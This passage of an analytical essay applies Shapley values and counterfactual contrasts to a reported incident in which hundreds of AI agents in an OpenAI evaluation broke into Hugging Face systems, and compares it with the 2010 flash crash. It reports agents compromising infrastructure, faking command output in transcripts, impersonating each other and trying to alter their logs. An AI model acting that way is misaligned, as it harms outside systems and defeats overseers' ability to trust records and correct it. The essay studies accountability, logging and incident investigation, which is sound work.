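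Adding the developer as a separate player changes the Shapley shares considerably. If the break-in needed both OpenAI's decision and m of the 700 agents, OpenAI adds the whole harm whenever at least m agents have joined before it, so its share is (701 − m)/701. This share is 99.9 per cent if one agent was enough, 50 per cent if 350 were needed, and 0.1 per cent if all 700 were. It makes little sense for a company's share to shrink because the harm needed more of its own agents. Treating OpenAI and its agents as one player avoids this. The harm would then be divided between OpenAI and outsiders, such as the people who had left Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. A court would first have to decide whether any of those outsiders had failed in a duty.

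OpenAI also makes claims about safeguards it had not applied to the test. It says its present monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. In preliminary experiments, it found that the instructions and software it uses in its coding product reduced a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure to less than 1 per cent of the earlier level.

Again, the threshold determines whether such a reduction would have been enough. One per cent of 700 agents is seven, and if one agent could have broken in, so could seven. But agents joined partly because others had, so the number might have fallen by much more than a factor of 100. In the published investigations, nobody outside OpenAI has checked these claims. The agreed scope of Wijk and colleagues' work excluded how well safeguards worked and how the behaviour arose in training.

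### One crash, several contrasts

Each of these candidates involves comparing what happened with a different alternative: the same agents with solvable tasks, the same test with another model, or no test at all. Philosophers call the alternative a contrast. In the Halpern–Pearl definitions, the contrast is x′ and can be any value that prevents the outcome, but investigators usually have a particular alternative in mind.

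The "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 shows how much this choice matters. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, fell nearly 1,000 points, quickly recovered most of the loss, and ended the day down about 350. That September, two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published a joint report on the causes.

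According to excerpts reprinted by TraderPlanet, the market was already unusually volatile, with fewer buyers and sellers than normal. At 2:32 p.m., a large trader started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its other investments. E-Minis are bets on the future value of the S&P 500 share index. Daly's *The Telltale Trade* names the trader as the asset manager Waddell & Reed.

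The program aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* adds that it did so regardless of price or time. If others trade 10,000 contracts in one minute, for example, the program sells 900 in the next. If nervous traders then pass the same contracts back and forth and the volume rises to 50,000, it sells 4,500, although nobody new wants to buy. The program and the other traders were therefore reacting to each other.

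The regulators compared the sale with a more careful one. WatersTechnology lists three other ways the trader could have sold, which were to use a single large block, go through an intermediary, or manage the trade personally. Compared with those alternatives, the choice of program stands out as the cause. James Angel, a finance professor quoted by the Los Angeles Times (2010), called it "a case of sloppy order execution".

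*The Flash Crash* (Andrei Kirilenko, Albert Kyle and colleagues, 2017) uses a different contrast, comparing records of individual E-Mini trades on 6 May with those from the three days before. It found that the most active high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, did not change their pattern of trading when prices fell, although many people had blamed high-frequency traders for the crash. The large sale therefore explains what made 6 May different from the previous days better than these firms' behaviour does. This does not show that the crash would have happened without high-frequency trading, because something present every day can still be necessary for a disaster, as oxygen is for a forest fire.

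In 2015, American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his home in London. They accused him of spoofing, which meant placing large orders to sell E-Minis that he intended to cancel, and said that this had contributed to the crash. They were comparing what happened with what would have happened if he had traded lawfully. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to spoofing and wire fraud, but neither offence required proof that he had caused the crash. He had also used similar tactics on many days when the market did not crash, so his orders were not sufficient by themselves to cause one. They might still have made the difference in a market as fragile as it was on 6 May.

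| Inquiry | What it compared the crash with | Cause it selected |
|---|---|---|
| SEC–CFTC report | The same sale, made more carefully | The selling program |
| Kirilenko and colleagues | Trading on the three previous days | The large sale, not a change by high-frequency traders |
| Sarao's prosecutors | The same day without deceptive orders | Spoofing, as a contributor |

According to testimony in May 2010, the SEC was already working on rules to pause trading in a share if its price moved too far, though the investigation was not yet complete. That remedy suggests a fourth contrast, with a market that had such pauses. Pauses might have stopped the fall regardless of who started it, so they were a sensible remedy even while the cause was in doubt.

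We also have to specify what the outcome is being contrasted with. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) says that the joint report described two crises, one in E-Minis and another in individual shares. In the second, over 20,000 trades went through at prices more than 60 per cent away from those of moments before, some at a penny or less. The selling program traded only E-Minis, so explaining those share prices also requires explaining why other traders withdrew. If the question is why the market ended the day lower instead of unchanged, fears about Greek government debt may matter more than any of the three causes in the table.

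These answers can all be true because each concerns a different comparison, but they are not equally well supported. The trading records can show directly whether high-frequency traders behaved as they had on earlier days, but not how prices would have moved if Waddell & Reed had sold by hand, because that depends on how thousands of other traders would have responded.

### What records and reruns would be needed?

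The regulators had excellent records of the flash crash. For their preliminary report alone, they analysed trades in 19 billion shares and the best prices offered for more than 7,800 securities at every millisecond of the day, according to Euromoney's *FX comment*. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe* reported that the preliminary report already singled out one firm that had sold but not bought between 2:32 and 2:51, among about 250 that traded E-Minis that hour. But the regulators did not know how each trader would have responded to different prices.

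The Hugging Face investigators had the opposite advantage. They could read the agents' written reasoning, but their record of events had several gaps:

- The transcripts did not give the time of each action. In a test on about 139,000 known times, the reconstructed times had a median error of 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours.
- Agents had faked the recorded output of commands in at least 96 transcripts. All the fakes that Wijk and colleagues found were small tests, though they could not rule out subtler ones.
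- Resets had erased some activity. Of 100 sampled messages, the investigators traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them and another six only to an agent.

Errors in timing matter most in cases of preemption. If two agents made the same discovery within a minute of each other, an investigator relying on a wrong time could credit or blame the agent whose discovery made no difference.

The investigators also depended on AI to read the transcripts because many ran to millions of tokens. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It made errors that they did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. A model from another developer, or several independent models, would have been a useful check.

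Finding the threshold m would require reruns with fewer agents. If groups of a given size always succeeded or always failed, ten runs, each halving the range of possible sizes, would be enough to find m among 700. But chance affects the outcome, so each size tested might need 20 attempts, or 200 in total. Each attempt could last several days and would need a sealed copy of the systems under attack. The result would apply only to randomly chosen groups, since a group with a good coordinator might succeed with fewer members.

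Wijk and colleagues could not have run any such test on the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident and closed it to researchers. That was a reasonable way to prevent another attack, but a sealed copy kept for investigators would have left reruns possible. Investigators would also need the saved state of each agent and its tools, including the position in any sequence of random numbers. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that saved states can omit this position.

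Testing the variables that affect all the agents at once would take less compute. An investigator could repeat the evaluation with only solvable tasks, with no way to leave messages, or with a correct description of the scorer. Testing every combination of these three changes would take eight versions, or 160 runs at 20 attempts each. Smaller evaluations would take even less compute, but they might not reproduce the failure, because the agents discovered one another as a result of so many running at the same time.

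A reliable record of who did what would help with all of these questions. Names on the message board didn't establish who wrote a message, because any agent could post under any name, and on 13 July one admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another. The agents then adopted digital signatures, which let readers check that a message came from the holder of a particular key. By the end of that day, 19 of them had posted keys and sent 429 signed messages. At least one agent trusted a signature without checking it.

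In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Alan Chan, Kevin Wei and colleagues (2025) propose shared systems for tying actions to particular agents and their users. For a case like this one, each log entry would also need the model version, the run, the time, and the messages the agent had read before acting, since agents influenced one another mainly through what they read. Agents should not be able to edit these logs, because many of the agents in July tried to alter theirs.

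METR, the evaluation organisation where two of the investigators work, wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. According to The Decoder, the proposal calls for investigators, ideally independent of the company, to examine what motives drove the agents and how training and deployment produced those motives. The July investigation partly explained the agents' motives, but its agreed scope excluded how training and deployment had produced them.
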